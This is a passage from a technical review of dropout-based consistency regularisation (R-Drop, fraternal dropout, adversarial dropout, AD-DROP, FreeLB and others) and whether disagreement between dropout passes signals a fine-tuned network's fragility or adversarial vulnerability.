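$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(X - M_\beta\odot X),\,Y\big)\big],$$

where $M_\beta$ is a random pattern with ones at the positions to remove, ⊙ multiplies element by element and $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss. These masks act on pixels, words or moments in a time series, not on hidden units.

With a ResNet, a common type of image network, on the small photographs of CIFAR-100, stronger masking improved tolerance of perturbation but made the fine-tuned copy's labels match the original model's less often. Dropout disagreement doesn't measure this change because it compares passes through a single network. If the original labels a dog correctly in all ten passes and the copy labels it as a wolf in all ten, both have a flip rate of zero. An engineer who fine-tunes a network to make its passes agree should therefore check how many of its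 labels have changed.

### Vulnerability during the same run

Adversarial robustness can rise and then fall during fine-tuning. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer with seven methods, including full fine-tuning and LoRA, and attacked it at intervals during training, every 50 steps at first. The attack could change each pixel by at most one of its 256 brightness levels. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs of everyday objects, ordinary accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%. It fell slightly more slowly with LoRA and other methods that work in or around the attention layers. Accuracy on images in other styles, such as sketches, closely followed ordinary accuracy.

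Li and colleagues suggest that the network first benefits from robust features learned in pretraining and then picks up many weak features that an attacker can easily change. The measurements fit this idea, but their mathematical model gives it little support. In that model, full fine-tuning doubles every weight of a linear classifier, which changes no labels. Their formula shows an effect only because it treats two uses of the same feature as independent.

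They did not run dropout passes, and no published study appears to track dropout disagreement and adversarial vulnerability together through fine-tuning. Caiado and Hahsler fine-tuned 19 transformers for five epochs each, but measured the effect of dropout only at the end. Studies of backdoors report disagreement by epoch, though for deliberately poisoned models.

A suitable experiment would save checkpoints often in the first few hundred steps and less often afterwards. At each checkpoint, it would run the same dropout masks over the same training and held-out inputs, and record the margin, the flip rate, the mutual information and whether the full model was right. It would also find the smallest adversarial perturbation that changes each predicted label, and measure accuracy on shifted inputs. Repeating this with full fine-tuning and LoRA, with and without dropout in training, and with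 several random seeds would separate effects that existing studies mix together.

Correlating disagreement with fragility over the course of fine-tuning would not be enough, because almost everything changes as training proceeds. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) illustrates the problem, though with a different signal and another meaning of fragility. It examined language models that had been trained repeatedly on the same solutions and then lost performance under further training. The signal, *B*, reflects how far a checkpoint has moved from the starting model. On an arithmetic task, *B* had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the later drop in performance. But the checkpoints fell into three groups by amount of repetition, and the group alone gave a correlation of 0.92. On mathematics problems with larger models, *B* identified the models trained with heavy repetition but did not track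 how much performance they lost, and one other model had a high *B* without the collapse.

For dropout, the equivalent check compares inputs within a single checkpoint. Among inputs with similar margins, those with higher flip rates should need smaller adversarial perturbations. If they don't, any correlation across checkpoints may come only from the amount of training.

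## Training dropout passes to agree

An engineer can train a network to make its ten dropout passes over the dog photograph agree. The usual way is to add a consistency loss, which penalises the difference between two predictions for the same input. Such penalties have raised accuracy on many tasks. They also train the network to minimise dropout disagreement, so low disagreement may be weaker evidence that the network is robust after this kind of training than before it.

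### From the Pi model to fraternal dropout

*Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Laine and Aila, 2016) introduced the Pi model, which learns from image collections in which only a few images have labels. The network processes each image twice, with a new dropout mask and new random noise each time. The loss includes the squared difference between the two passes' predicted probabilities for every image, plus the usual prediction error of one pass for labelled images. Since the image is the same in both passes, Laine and Aila treat any difference between the predictions as an error, which training can reduce even without a label.

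They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with labels for 4,000 images. The error rate was 35.6% when the network learned from the labelled images alone and 16.6% with the Pi model. With labels for all 50,000 images, the error rate fell only from 7.3% to 6.9%.

The weight of the consistency loss had to start at zero and rise slowly over the first 80 epochs. If it rose too fast, the network easily got stuck in a state where it did not classify the images meaningfully. A network that gives every image the same probabilities has a consistency loss of zero, so the penalty needs the labels to keep it useful. (*Adversarial dropout*, a later variant, *Adversarial Dropout for Supervised and Semi-supervised Learning* (2017), replaces one of the random masks with an adversarial one.)

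Ma, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization*, compared a sub-model with the full model instead. They wanted to close the gap between the full model's output and the average output of all the sub-models. To save computation, their penalty uses one random mask per training example. This changes what the penalty measures. If $z_s$ is the output under mask *s* and $z_0$ is the full model's output, then

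$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_s - z_0\|^2 = \|\mathbb{E}[z_s] - z_0\|^2 + \sum_c \mathrm{Var}(z_{s,c}).$$

The left-hand side, the average penalty, includes both the gap that Ma and colleagues wanted to close and the variance between dropout passes. In the earlier example with 100 units that each contribute 0.1 or −0.1 to a score, the average score over all masks equals the full model's score of 0.8, so there is no gap. But at a dropout rate of 0.1, the variance between passes is 0.11, which the penalty would reduce.

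On CIFAR-10 with all labels, the penalty reduced the error rate from 12.8% to 12.2%. Averaging 100 dropout passes gave the same reduction for a network trained without the penalty, but did not further improve the network trained with it.

Żołna, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Fraternal Dropout*, went back to comparing two sub-models. They worked mainly with recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time, and penalised the squared difference between the scores before the softmax. They also proved what this penalty is:

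$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_s - z_{s'}\|^2 = 2\sum_c \mathrm{Var}(z_{s,c}),$$

where *s* and *s'* are two independent masks. Fraternal dropout therefore trains the network to minimise the variance between passes and nothing else. Żołna and colleagues showed that this penalty is at most four times the one from Ma and colleagues. The two equations together give a tighter limit of twice.

The improvements were modest. On a standard set of newspaper text, perplexity fell from 57.3 to 56.8, and on a set of Wikipedia articles from 65.8 to 64.1. Żołna and colleagues also ran trials of each penalty with randomly chosen settings on the newspaper text. The two penalties' best results were equal, but 14 of 203 trials with fraternal dropout beat ordinary training, compared with 6 of 208 for the penalty from Ma and colleagues.

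| Method | What it compares | Quantity | Penalty | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi model | Two sub-models | Output probabilities | Squared difference | One pass, labelled inputs only |
| Expectation-linear dropout | A sub-model and the full model | Final output | Squared difference | The sub-model's pass |
| Fraternal dropout | Two sub-models | Scores before the softmax | Squared difference | Both passes |
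| R-Drop | Two sub-models | Output probabilities | Symmetric KL divergence | Both passes |

*R-Drop* describes expectation-linear and fraternal dropout as methods that compare hidden states. This is imprecise, because both compare the last layer's outputs.

### How R-Drop works

R-Drop (2021) is the best-known method of this kind. At each training step, it puts two copies of every input into the same batch and draws a separate dropout mask for each copy. It then adds the prediction losses of the two passes to a weighted symmetric KL divergence between their probabilities:

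$$L = -\ln q_{1,y} - \ln q_{2,y} + \alpha\,d(q_1,q_2),$$

where $q_{1,y}$ and $q_{2,y}$ are the probabilities that the two passes give to the correct class *y*, and α is the weight of the consistency loss. Finally, it updates the weights, which both sub-models share.

Suppose there are two classes and the passes assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct one. The prediction losses are 0.11 and 1.20, and the divergence is 0.91, so with α = 1 the total is 2.22. If both passes assigned 0.52, the prediction losses would also add up to 1.31, but the divergence would be zero.

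As in ordinary fine-tuning with dropout, the masks add about $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2q(1-q)$ to the average prediction loss of each pass when there are two classes, where *s* is the size of the noise in the margin *m* and *q* is the full model's probability for the correct class. The symmetric KL divergence averages about $s^2q(1-q)$. The R-Drop loss is therefore approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \approx 2\ln(1+e^{-m}) + (1+\alpha)\,s^2\,q(1-q).$$

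With α = 1, R-Drop doubles the penalty that dropout imposes anyway, and with α = 5 it makes it six times as heavy.

*R-Drop* also gives a theoretical guarantee for a linear model with normalised scores. If the KL divergence between two passes, averaged over masks and training examples, is at most ε, then

$$\big|L_{\text{full}} - \mathbb{E}[L_{\text{sub}}]\big| \le c\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $L_{\text{full}}$ is the full model's average prediction loss on the training data, $L_{\text{sub}}$ is a random sub-model's, and *c* is a constant. Because of the square root, the divergence has to fall to a quarter to halve the limit.

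The guarantee covers very little of what "fragile" can mean. It applies only to training data, and it limits the difference between two losses without limiting either loss. A classifier that gives both classes a probability of 0.5 for every input has ε = 0 and equal losses, but it has learned nothing. The proof applies the masks directly to the class scores, so it doesn't cover masks on hidden units. It also doesn't cover changes to the input.

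### What the penalty does for accuracy

R-Drop's developers tested it on 18 datasets. On GLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, fine-tuning with R-Drop raised the average score from 82.85 to 84.06 for BERT-base and from 88.93 to 89.73 for RoBERTa-large. These scores come from development sets, with the weight α adjusted for each task, so they may be slightly inflated. For models trained from scratch on eight translation tasks, the average BLEU score rose from 32.44 to 34.68. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

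Showing the network each input twice explains little of R-Drop's gain. In German-to-English translation, the score was 34.64 with ordinary training, 34.93 with two passes and no penalty for disagreement, and 37.25 with R-Drop. Fraternal dropout scored only 35.04 in the same study, although R-Drop's developers ran that comparison themselves. Using three passes instead of two made almost no difference.

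*R-Block* (Wang and Hu, 2023) adapted the idea to convolutional networks. It uses two complementary masks, so each pass keeps the regions of the image features that the other drops. On CIFAR-100, a small image network scored 71.3% without dropout, 70.5% with ordinary dropout and 72.4% with R-Block. Wang and Hu report the best accuracy from each run, which somewhat inflates all three scores.

In terms of the five properties of fragility, all these results show fewer errors on ordinary inputs. None of the experiments includes an attack.

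### Agreement inside an adapter

The most recent method in this line applies the penalty inside a LoRA adapter (the product *BA*). Some methods for fine-tuning on several tasks at once use several *B* matrices and a router that weights them for each input. *CD-LoRA* (Zha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the router. It passes each input through the shared matrix *A* twice, with different dropout masks, and penalises the difference between the results.

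Two Qwen2.5 language models were fine-tuned for one epoch on 12 tasks, including sentiment analysis, common-sense reasoning and school mathematics. With the 7-billion-weight model, average accuracy was 82.10% with plain LoRA, 83.12% with a router-based method and 83.92% with CD-LoRA. With the 14-billion-weight model, the figures were 83.45%, 84.72% and 85.90%, in the same order.

Most of this improvement over the router-based method may come from removing the router rather than from the penalty. In a separate test on five tasks, removing the router raised accuracy by 0.70 points, and adding the penalty raised it by a further 0.27. The penalty had a larger effect on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks that were not in the training data, where it raised average accuracy from 52.07% to 53.31%. Zha and colleagues used a fixed random seed, so it is hard to tell how much of these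 small differences is due to chance.

Their explanation for the method is doubtful. They argue that the penalty reduces the curvature of the adapter's first step, and with it the gap between training with dropout and prediction without it. But that step multiplies the masked input by *A*, which is a linear operation. It has no curvature, and its average over masks already equals its output with dropout off. What the penalty does reduce is the variance:

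$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h_1-h_2\|^2 = \frac{2p}{1-p}\sum_i x_i^2\,\|a_i\|^2,$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two results, $x_i$ is input *i* to the adapter and $a_i$ is the column of *A* that multiplies it. The penalty therefore works like weight decay on *A*, with more weight on the columns that receive large inputs.

Dividing *A* by 10 and multiplying *B* by 10 leaves the adapter's output the same under every mask but makes the penalty 100 times smaller. Training can therefore reduce the penalty without making the model's answers agree more. Zha and colleagues report accuracy, memory use and the similarity of the learned matrices, but not how much the final answers varied between passes.

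The benefit may also come partly from reducing noise that dropout introduced. In *ALLoRA* (2024), dropout inside LoRA did the most harm in short fine-tuning runs (a single epoch is short) and helped only in long ones, where it prevented overfitting.

### Very large dropout

*Fine-tuning with Very Large Dropout* (Zhang and Bottou, 2024) instead raises the dropout rate far above the usual range and leaves out the agreement penalty, with the aim of improving accuracy on shifted inputs. At a rate of 0.9, two masks share on average only about 5% of the units that at least one keeps. Each sub-model must predict the label from a small and almost separate part of the network, so training favours many redundant features over a few strong ones. If some features stop working in new conditions, others may still work.

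Such rates make it nearly impossible to train an ordinary network from scratch. Zhang and Bottou argue that fine-tuning a large network on a small dataset is close to a linear problem, in which training mainly recombines features the network already has.

Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *High-Rate Mixout*, could not reproduce Zhang and Bottou's results under the default settings of a standard benchmark for shifted images. They point out that Zhang and Bottou used a different optimiser and trained for twice as long, which could explain the difference. Their alternative, Mixout, replaces randomly chosen weights with their pretrained values at each step instead of setting units to zero. It worked best when it replaced 80% or 90% of the weights, with accuracy on shifted images comparable to that of 18 combined models.

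High rates have since been used in pretraining too, but to skip whole layers at random. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) trained language models of up to 8.2 billion weights this way, with maximum rates of up to 0.99. For most of training, these models had a lower loss than ordinary ones for the same amount of computation.

Very large dropout and Mixout are both meant to make models accurate on shifted inputs, and neither directly penalises disagreement between dropout passes. If they work, a model can be robust to shifted inputs without a consistency loss.

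### Agreeing on wrong answers

The main objection to using dropout disagreement as a diagnostic after such training is that the consistency loss does not depend on the correct answer. In the two-class approximation, the divergence between passes is about $s^2q(1-q)$, which falls if the masks have less effect or if the prediction moves away from the decision boundary in either direction. A network can therefore lower the penalty by becoming more confident in a wrong answer.

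For labelled examples, the prediction loss works against this. Suppose the full model leans slightly towards the wrong label, with *m* = −0.2 and *s* = 1, and training with α = 5 could move *m* to −2. The disagreement terms would fall by roughly 0.9, but the prediction losses would rise by 2.7, so the total loss would increase. An unlabelled image in the Pi model has no prediction loss to oppose such a move. New inputs have no labels either, and whether the network is confidently wrong about them depends on what it learned from the training data.

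The penalty can also make errors harder to detect without making the network any more confident. If the full model labels a held-out photograph wrongly with a margin of 0.5 and *s* is 0.8, the flip rate is about 27%, and there is a 95% chance that ten passes will show at least one flip. If training halves *s*, that chance falls to 67%, and if it halves *s* again, to 6%. As long as *s* shrinks by the same factor for all inputs, their ranking stays the same, and an engineer can recover the signal with more passes or a higher dropout rate. But the penalty is largest for the inputs with the most disagreement, which are the ones the signal is supposed to flag. If training reduces *s* most for these inputs, the ranking gets worse.

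Some indirect evidence supports the objection. After Ma and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with their penalty, averaging 100 passes no longer improved its results, which suggests that the passes contained little information that the full model lacked. As they increased the penalty's weight, the gap between the full model and the average of the passes kept shrinking, but accuracy stopped improving.

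Too heavy a penalty on disagreement can reduce accuracy. With R-Drop, accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 84.5% at a penalty weight of α = 0.5 to 82.3% at α = 1.5. In CD-LoRA, a small penalty raised the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model from 80.69% to 81.23%, but a much larger one lowered it to 80.25%. So among models trained to agree, the one whose passes agree most is not necessarily the most accurate.

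There is also evidence that training passes to agree doesn't produce many more confident mistakes, which would be the worst version of the objection. Perplexity rises sharply when a model gives the correct word a very low probability. R-Drop lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 26.62 to 24.94 for one model and from 18.87 to 18.07 for a stronger one, and fraternal dropout lowered it as well. If confident mistakes had become much more common, perplexity would probably have risen. But perplexity measures the full model's probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the remaining disagreement still identifies errors, and *R-Drop* reports no test of calibration or error detection.

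### Whether the added stability is real

Defenders of these methods can reply that if a network's passes agree on new inputs, it has become less sensitive to missing units, whatever caused the agreement. This stability may also improve other properties. For example, the noise penalty that Hua and colleagues used in fine-tuning BERT improved accuracy on held-out sentence pairs.

The most striking evidence for this reply comes from temporal ensembling, a variant of the Pi model that compares each prediction with an average of the network's predictions from earlier epochs. Laine and Aila trained it on photographs of house numbers after replacing some of the labels with random ones. Accuracy barely fell when half the labels were random and stayed above 90% when 80% were random, while ordinary training did much worse. Consistency helped the network avoid learning the wrong labels, even though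 it could have agreed with itself while predicting them.

That result depends on the kind of labelling mistake. Random labels contradict one another, since similar images get different labels, and a consistent network can't fit them all. If someone had labelled every wolf in snow as a dog, the network could learn that rule and apply it consistently, and the consistency loss wouldn't discourage this.

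CD-LoRA's larger gain on unfamiliar reasoning tasks also fits the reply, but it is a single small result. The argument is weaker still for attacks, because a consistency loss on hidden masks does not necessarily make the network less sensitive to particular pixels.

An engineer can test both sides of the argument on a particular network by training it with and without the penalty and comparing flip rates separately for right and wrong answers. Including disturbances not used in training, such as Gaussian noise in the hidden layers, would help. If the network trained to agree is steadier under its usual dropout masks but not under the new noise, it has mostly learned to cope with dropout. If it is steadier under both, but just as steady on its errors as on its correct answers, the stability is real but disagreement no longer helps find the errors.

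## Training with adversarial masks and adversarial inputs

Even if ten random passes over the dog photograph all give "dog", another mask may produce "wolf". Few random masks are harmful, so a network that uses R-Drop or a similar consistency loss is seldom trained on one. Some methods search for harmful masks and train the network on them. Others combine dropout with adversarial perturbations of the input. Despite the word "adversarial", most of the researchers wanted better accuracy on ordinary data and never attacked the networks they trained.

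### How adversarial dropout chooses a mask

At each training step, adversarial dropout draws a random mask and then changes some of its entries to do as much harm as possible. Trying every combination of changes would take far too long, so *Adversarial Dropout for Supervised and Semi-supervised Learning* estimates each unit's effect from a gradient:

$$g_i = y_i\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial y_i},$$

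where $y_i$ is the normal output of unit *i* and *D* measures how far the network's prediction is from a target. The derivative gives the effect of a small change in the output, and multiplying it by the output extends the estimate to switching the unit off. If $g_i$ is negative, the unit brings the prediction closer to the target, so dropping it should increase *D*. If $g_i$ is positive, keeping the unit should increase *D*.

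The method changes the most influential entries first, dropping or restoring each unit according to the sign of $g_i$. It stops once it has changed a set share δ of the mask. Without this limit, the search could disconnect the whole layer and leave the network nothing to learn from. (The printed formula limits the Euclidean distance between the masks divided by the number of units. In a layer of 256 units, that quantity never exceeds 0.06, so the limit of 0.3 used in one experiment makes sense only as a share of entries.)

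In the earlier network with 100 units, 54 contributions of 0.1 support "dog" and 46 of −0.1 oppose it. Suppose a random mask drops five units of each kind, which leaves the score at 0.8 before rescaling. Dropping another supporting unit lowers the score by 0.1, and so does restoring one of the five opposing units. Nine such changes make the score negative, so changing less than 10% of the mask is enough to turn "dog" into "wolf".

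The estimate is exact for this network's score, but in a deep network, ranking units one at a time can miss harmful combinations, such as the four critical units in Llama-3.2-1B.

Once it has the mask, the method trains the network on both sub-models. If $q_{\text{rand}}$ and $q_{\text{adv}}$ are the probabilities under the random and the adversarial mask, the loss is

$$L = -\ln q_{\text{rand},y} + \lambda\,D(t,\,q_{\text{adv}}),$$

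where *y* is the correct class, λ is a weight and *t* is the target. In the labelled version, *t* is the correct label, so the second term is a second prediction loss, for a sub-model that lacks some of its most useful units. In the virtual version, *t* is $q_{\text{rand}}$. The second term is then a consistency loss and needs no label.

The labelled version therefore penalises a harmful sub-model for being wrong, while the virtual version penalises it for making a different prediction from the random sub-model. The virtual search may even pick a mask that makes the network more confident in the same label, since that also increases the difference. If the search started from the random mask itself, the two predictions would be identical, *D* would be at its minimum and every $g_i$ would be zero, so the method calculates the gradient with dropout off.

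### Fewer errors on ordinary images

On MNIST with all 60,000 training labels, the average error rate was 0.53% with ordinary dropout, 0.50% with the Pi model and 0.46% with either version of adversarial dropout. Adversarial dropout therefore misclassified about four fewer of the 10,000 test images than the Pi model. With 1,000 labels, the error rate was 2.99% with ordinary dropout, 1.00% with the Pi model and 0.99% with virtual adversarial dropout, so adversarial masks were no real improvement on the Pi model's random ones.

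The best results on CIFAR-10 came from combining virtual adversarial dropout with virtual adversarial training, which searches for the small change to an image that most alters the prediction. With 4,000 labels, two versions of this combination had error rates of 10.07% and 9.22%, and no other method in the comparison got below 10.55%. With all 50,000 labels, their error rates were 4.40% and 4.73%, and the best result without the combination was 5.24%. Because both versions perturb the pixels as well as the masks, these figures don't show how much the masks contributed. Virtual adversarial dropout alone also beat the Pi model.

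All of these are error rates on unaltered test images. The experiments did not include an attack on the trained networks, even though some of the training methods in the comparison used adversarial inputs.

A smaller experiment compared two networks with 256 hidden units that had learned to reproduce MNIST digits. The one trained with adversarial dropout had fewer units that were useless for all inputs, but each input activated fewer units. This is probably because the search keeps removing the units the network relies on most, so others have to learn something useful.

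This training could raise or lower dropout disagreement. Spreading the work over more units makes a random mask less harmful, but if fewer units are active for a given photograph, each active one may matter more. The experiment did not measure disagreement between passes with random masks.

### Recurrent networks and a bound on disagreement

Park, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Dropout for Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended the method to networks that process a sequence step by step. The same units work at every step, so one mask applies to the whole sequence, and a unit's estimated effect is the sum of its effects over all steps. Because changing one entry alters the effects of the others, they also improved the search by making part of the allowed changes, recalculating the effects and then making the rest.

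They proved that their penalty is an upper bound on the average penalty for random masks. Let $q_0$ be the full model's prediction and $q_s$ the prediction under mask *s*. If $q_{\text{adv}}$ comes from the worst mask within the limit δ, then

$$\mathbb{E}_s\,D(q_0,q_s) \le D(q_0,q_{\text{adv}}),$$

as long as all the random masks are also within the limit. The proof is short, because an average can't exceed the maximum. If the worst permitted mask hardly changes the prediction, random masks of the same size can't change it much either. The reverse does not hold.

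The condition on the random masks is hard to meet. In one experiment, the layer had 100 units and the adversary could change 3% of the mask, or three units. At a dropout rate of 0.1, which the comparison networks used, fewer than 1% of random masks drop three units or fewer. Even at a rate of 0.03, about a third drop more than three. The bound also assumes that the search finds the worst mask, but the search is approximate, so the penalty calculated in training can be lower than the true maximum.

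Park and colleagues also showed what the penalty contains when the starting mask is random and *D* is the squared difference:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|q_{\text{rand}}-q_{\text{adv}}\|^2 = \sum_c\Big[\mathrm{Var}(q_{\text{rand},c}) + \mathrm{Var}(q_{\text{adv},c}) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(q_{\text{rand},c},q_{\text{adv},c}) + \big(\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{rand},c}]-\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{adv},c}]\big)^2\Big].$$

Fraternal dropout penalises only the variance between random passes. The adversarial penalty also includes the gap between the average prediction under random masks and the average under harmful ones. A network's predictions could vary very little between random passes and still have a large gap, in which case only the adversarial penalty would be large.

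Park and colleagues trained networks to recognise MNIST digits from one pixel at a time, then measured each network's accuracy under 500 random and 500 adversarial dropout masks. Networks trained with random dropout alone were less accurate under the adversarial masks than under the random ones. Fraternal dropout improved accuracy under adversarial masks, and adversarial dropout improved it further. In networks trained with adversarial dropout, the adversarial masks also removed different units for different digits, while in the other networks they kept removing the same ones. Adversarial dropout therefore seems to have reduced the dependence on a few units. This is evidence of robustness to harmful masks, but not to harmful changes in the pixels.

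Adversarial dropout also improved ordinary accuracy. On the pixel-by-pixel digits, the error rate was 0.72% with either random or fraternal dropout and 0.64% with adversarial dropout. When the pixels came in a scrambled order, the error rate was 5.22% with random dropout, 5.12% with fraternal dropout and 5.03% with adversarial dropout. Perplexity was also lower with adversarial dropout than with fraternal dropout, at 56.4 versus 56.8 on newspaper text and 63.4 versus 64.1 on Wikipedia articles.

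The tests on film and product reviews used unaltered text. When the task was to decide whether each film review was positive, the error rate was 7.04% with random dropout, 6.35% with fraternal dropout and 6.01% with adversarial dropout. Virtual adversarial training, which here perturbed the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network), did slightly better at 5.91%, and combining it with adversarial dropout gave 5.69%. The combination did not help on product reviews, where its error rate was 5.62%, compared with 5.61% for virtual adversarial training and 5.60% for adversarial dropout alone.

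### A classifier trained to disagree

Adversarial dropout trains the whole network to withstand harmful masks. In adversarial dropout regularization, by contrast, one part of the network learns to make random passes disagree. Saito and colleagues designed it for cases where an engineer has labelled images from a source, such as computer graphics, but only unlabelled images from the target, such as real photographs. They divide the network into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of features, and a classifier, which turns the features into class probabilities. Dropout masks in the classifier produce two predictions, $q_1$ and $q_2$, for each target image. Each round of training has three steps:

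1. Both parts learn to classify the labelled source images.
2. The feature extractor stays fixed, and the classifier learns to increase the symmetric KL divergence between $q_1$ and $q_2$ on target images while still classifying the source images correctly.
3. The classifier stays fixed, and the feature extractor learns to reduce the same divergence. An extra term encourages the predictions to cover all the classes evenly.

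The classifier detects images near the decision boundary, and the feature extractor learns to move them away from it. Saito and colleagues found that the classifier had to keep training on source images in the second step for the method to work well. Repeating the third step several times per round also helped.

This method considerably improved accuracy on shifted inputs. The first three rows of the table are digit tasks, and the last two use 12 classes of objects with two different pretrained networks. The entropy method in the third column is a variant that Saito and colleagues built for comparison, in which the two parts are trained against each other on the prediction's entropy instead of on dropout disagreement.

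| Source and target | Source labels only | Entropy method | Dropout disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 67.1% | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| USPS to MNIST digits | 68.1% | 89.2% | 91.5% |
| MNIST to USPS digits | 77.0% | 89.6% | 91.3% |
| Synthetic to real objects, ResNet-101 | 52.4% | 57.0% | 74.8% |
| Synthetic to real objects, ResNeXt | 47.4% | 56.6% | 79.6% |

On digits, the two methods are close, given that results varied by one to four points between runs. On real objects, dropout disagreement worked much better. It also helped a network trained on street scenes from a video game to label the pixels of real street scenes. The overlap between predicted and true regions was 33.3%, compared with 26.4% for a method that only makes features from the game and real scenes hard to tell apart.

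The network trains on unlabelled images from the target domain, so the gains apply to a shift it has already seen. They don't show that it would perform well on a new kind of image, and Saito and colleagues did not test it against attacks.

As training went on, the classifier's dropout passes disagreed more on both target and source images, while its accuracy on target images rose. This is a counterexample to reading disagreement as fragility. Saito and colleagues suggest that the classifier learns to respond to details such as texture, which matter little for the label but help it produce disagreement.

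High disagreement could lower accuracy, so they trained a second classifier on the same features without the second step, and the table reports its accuracies. On real objects with ResNet-101, it scored 74.8%, only 0.9 points more than the classifier trained to disagree. In the transfer from house numbers to handwritten digits, however, the first classifier's accuracy often dropped as it became too sensitive to the masks, while the second classifier's stayed stable. A network trained to have high dropout disagreement can therefore classify almost as well as one without it, but not always.

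### Dropping the most influential attention positions

*AD-DROP* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to attention when fine-tuning language models. An attention layer calculates how much each token should draw on every other token, and each pair of tokens is a position in the layer's attention map. The paper first tests dropping different kinds of positions while fine-tuning RoBERTa to recognise paraphrases. Dropping the positions with the least influence on the prediction led the model to fit the training data quickly but do badly on held-out data. Dropping the most influential positions slowed the fitting and reduced overfitting.

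AD-DROP first runs each batch through the model without dropping any positions and takes the most probable label. It then calculates the gradient of that label's score with respect to every attention position. In each row, it marks a set share of positions with the highest gradients and drops each marked position with a set probability. Finally, it runs the batch again without the dropped positions and updates the weights using the correct labels.

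Yang and colleagues compute the gradient with the predicted label because the correct one would leak information about the answer into the choice of mask. They alternate epochs of AD-DROP with epochs of ordinary fine-tuning to keep the model from losing too much of the information it needs. Without this alternation, training failed under some settings.

On the development sets of GLUE, AD-DROP raised BERT-base's average score from 83.23 to 85.21 and RoBERTa-base's from 86.69 to 87.98. The gains on the hidden test sets were about half as large, from 80.78 to 81.65 for BERT-base and from 84.14 to 84.76 for RoBERTa-base. Development and test gains differed most on RTE, where BERT-base gained 4.3 points on the development set but 0.3 on the test set. Yang and colleagues searched over nine values for each of the method's two settings, which may have inflated the development gains.

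Much of AD-DROP's benefit doesn't depend on using the gradient to choose influential positions. On four small tasks, AD-DROP raised BERT-base's average development score by 3.1 points, and marking positions at random raised it by 2.2. For RoBERTa-base, the gains were 2.2 and 1.6 points. Random marking therefore achieved about 70% of AD-DROP's gain on both models. Using the gradient also slows training. Fine-tuning with AD-DROP in all layers took 3.6 to 4.5 times as long as usual, compared with about 1.3 to 1.4 times for random marking.

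Yang and colleagues also tested RoBERTa-base on two datasets unlike its training data. Accuracy rose from 69.83% to 70.49% on HANS, which contains sentence pairs designed to defeat shortcuts such as counting shared words. On PAWS-X, a set of difficult paraphrase questions, it rose from 47.90% to 51.25%, still about chance. Both datasets are deliberately hard, but neither was written to target this model. A real attacker would search for changes that make this particular model fail, and the main experiments include no such search.

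### One mask or several during an attack

Adversarial training usually perturbs the input. For a language model, researchers often perturb the word embeddings rather than the words themselves, because swapping words can change the meaning of a sentence. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a common way to find a harmful perturbation. It takes several small steps, each in the direction that increases the loss most, and pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds a size limit.

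Dropout interferes with the search for an adversarial perturbation. If the network draws a new mask at every step, each step improves the perturbation for a different sub-model, and a change that harms one sub-model may do less to the next. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) therefore draws one mask per batch and keeps it through all the steps. It adds up the weight gradients from every step and then updates the weights once, so the network learns from each intermediate perturbation as well as the last.

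The effect of the mask was tested by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large with three steps per batch. The scores are medians of five runs on development sets.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | FreeLB, new mask each step | FreeLB, one mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 85.61 | 87.14 | 88.13 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 67.57 | 69.31 | 71.12 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 90.69 | 90.93 | 91.42 |

Keeping the mask helped on all three tasks, though the gains on RTE and MRPC were smaller than the standard deviation between runs. On the GLUE test sets, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4. A combination of seven RoBERTa-large models scored 88.8, compared with RoBERTa's published score of 88.5.

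These scores are all on unaltered text. Zhu and colleagues measured robustness separately by running 2,000 steps of PGD on the embeddings and recording the largest increase in loss. The median increase on RTE was 0.00051 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.00030 after FreeLB. On CoLA it fell from 0.00061 to 0.00014, and on MRPC from 0.0102 to 0.0036. The networks trained with FreeLB were thus less sensitive to small changes in the embeddings. But the test doesn't measure accuracy under attack, because it covered only inputs that every model classified correctly and limited each perturbation to a size at which the FreeLB model kept the right label.

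An attacker who can change embeddings only within a tight size limit is not necessarily stronger than one who can only change words, although Zhu and colleagues argue that an attacker who can change embeddings freely is strictly stronger. One of their checks limited changes to 1% of the length of the whole input's embedding. Replacing one word in a 50-word text with an unrelated word changes the embedding by roughly $\sqrt{2/50}$, or 20%, of its length, if all the word vectors are about equally long. Word swaps could therefore fall far outside the range they tested.

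R-AT adds a consistency loss to this kind of training. Ni, Li and Kao (2022), in *R-AT*, calculate a single perturbation from the gradient of the ordinary loss, add it to the embeddings and run the perturbed input twice with different masks. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(L_{\text{adv},1}+L_{\text{adv},2}\right) + \alpha\,d(q_1,q_2),$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the prediction loss for the original input, and $L_{\text{adv},1}$ and $L_{\text{adv},2}$ are the losses for the two perturbed passes. The last term is R-Drop's penalty applied to a perturbed input.

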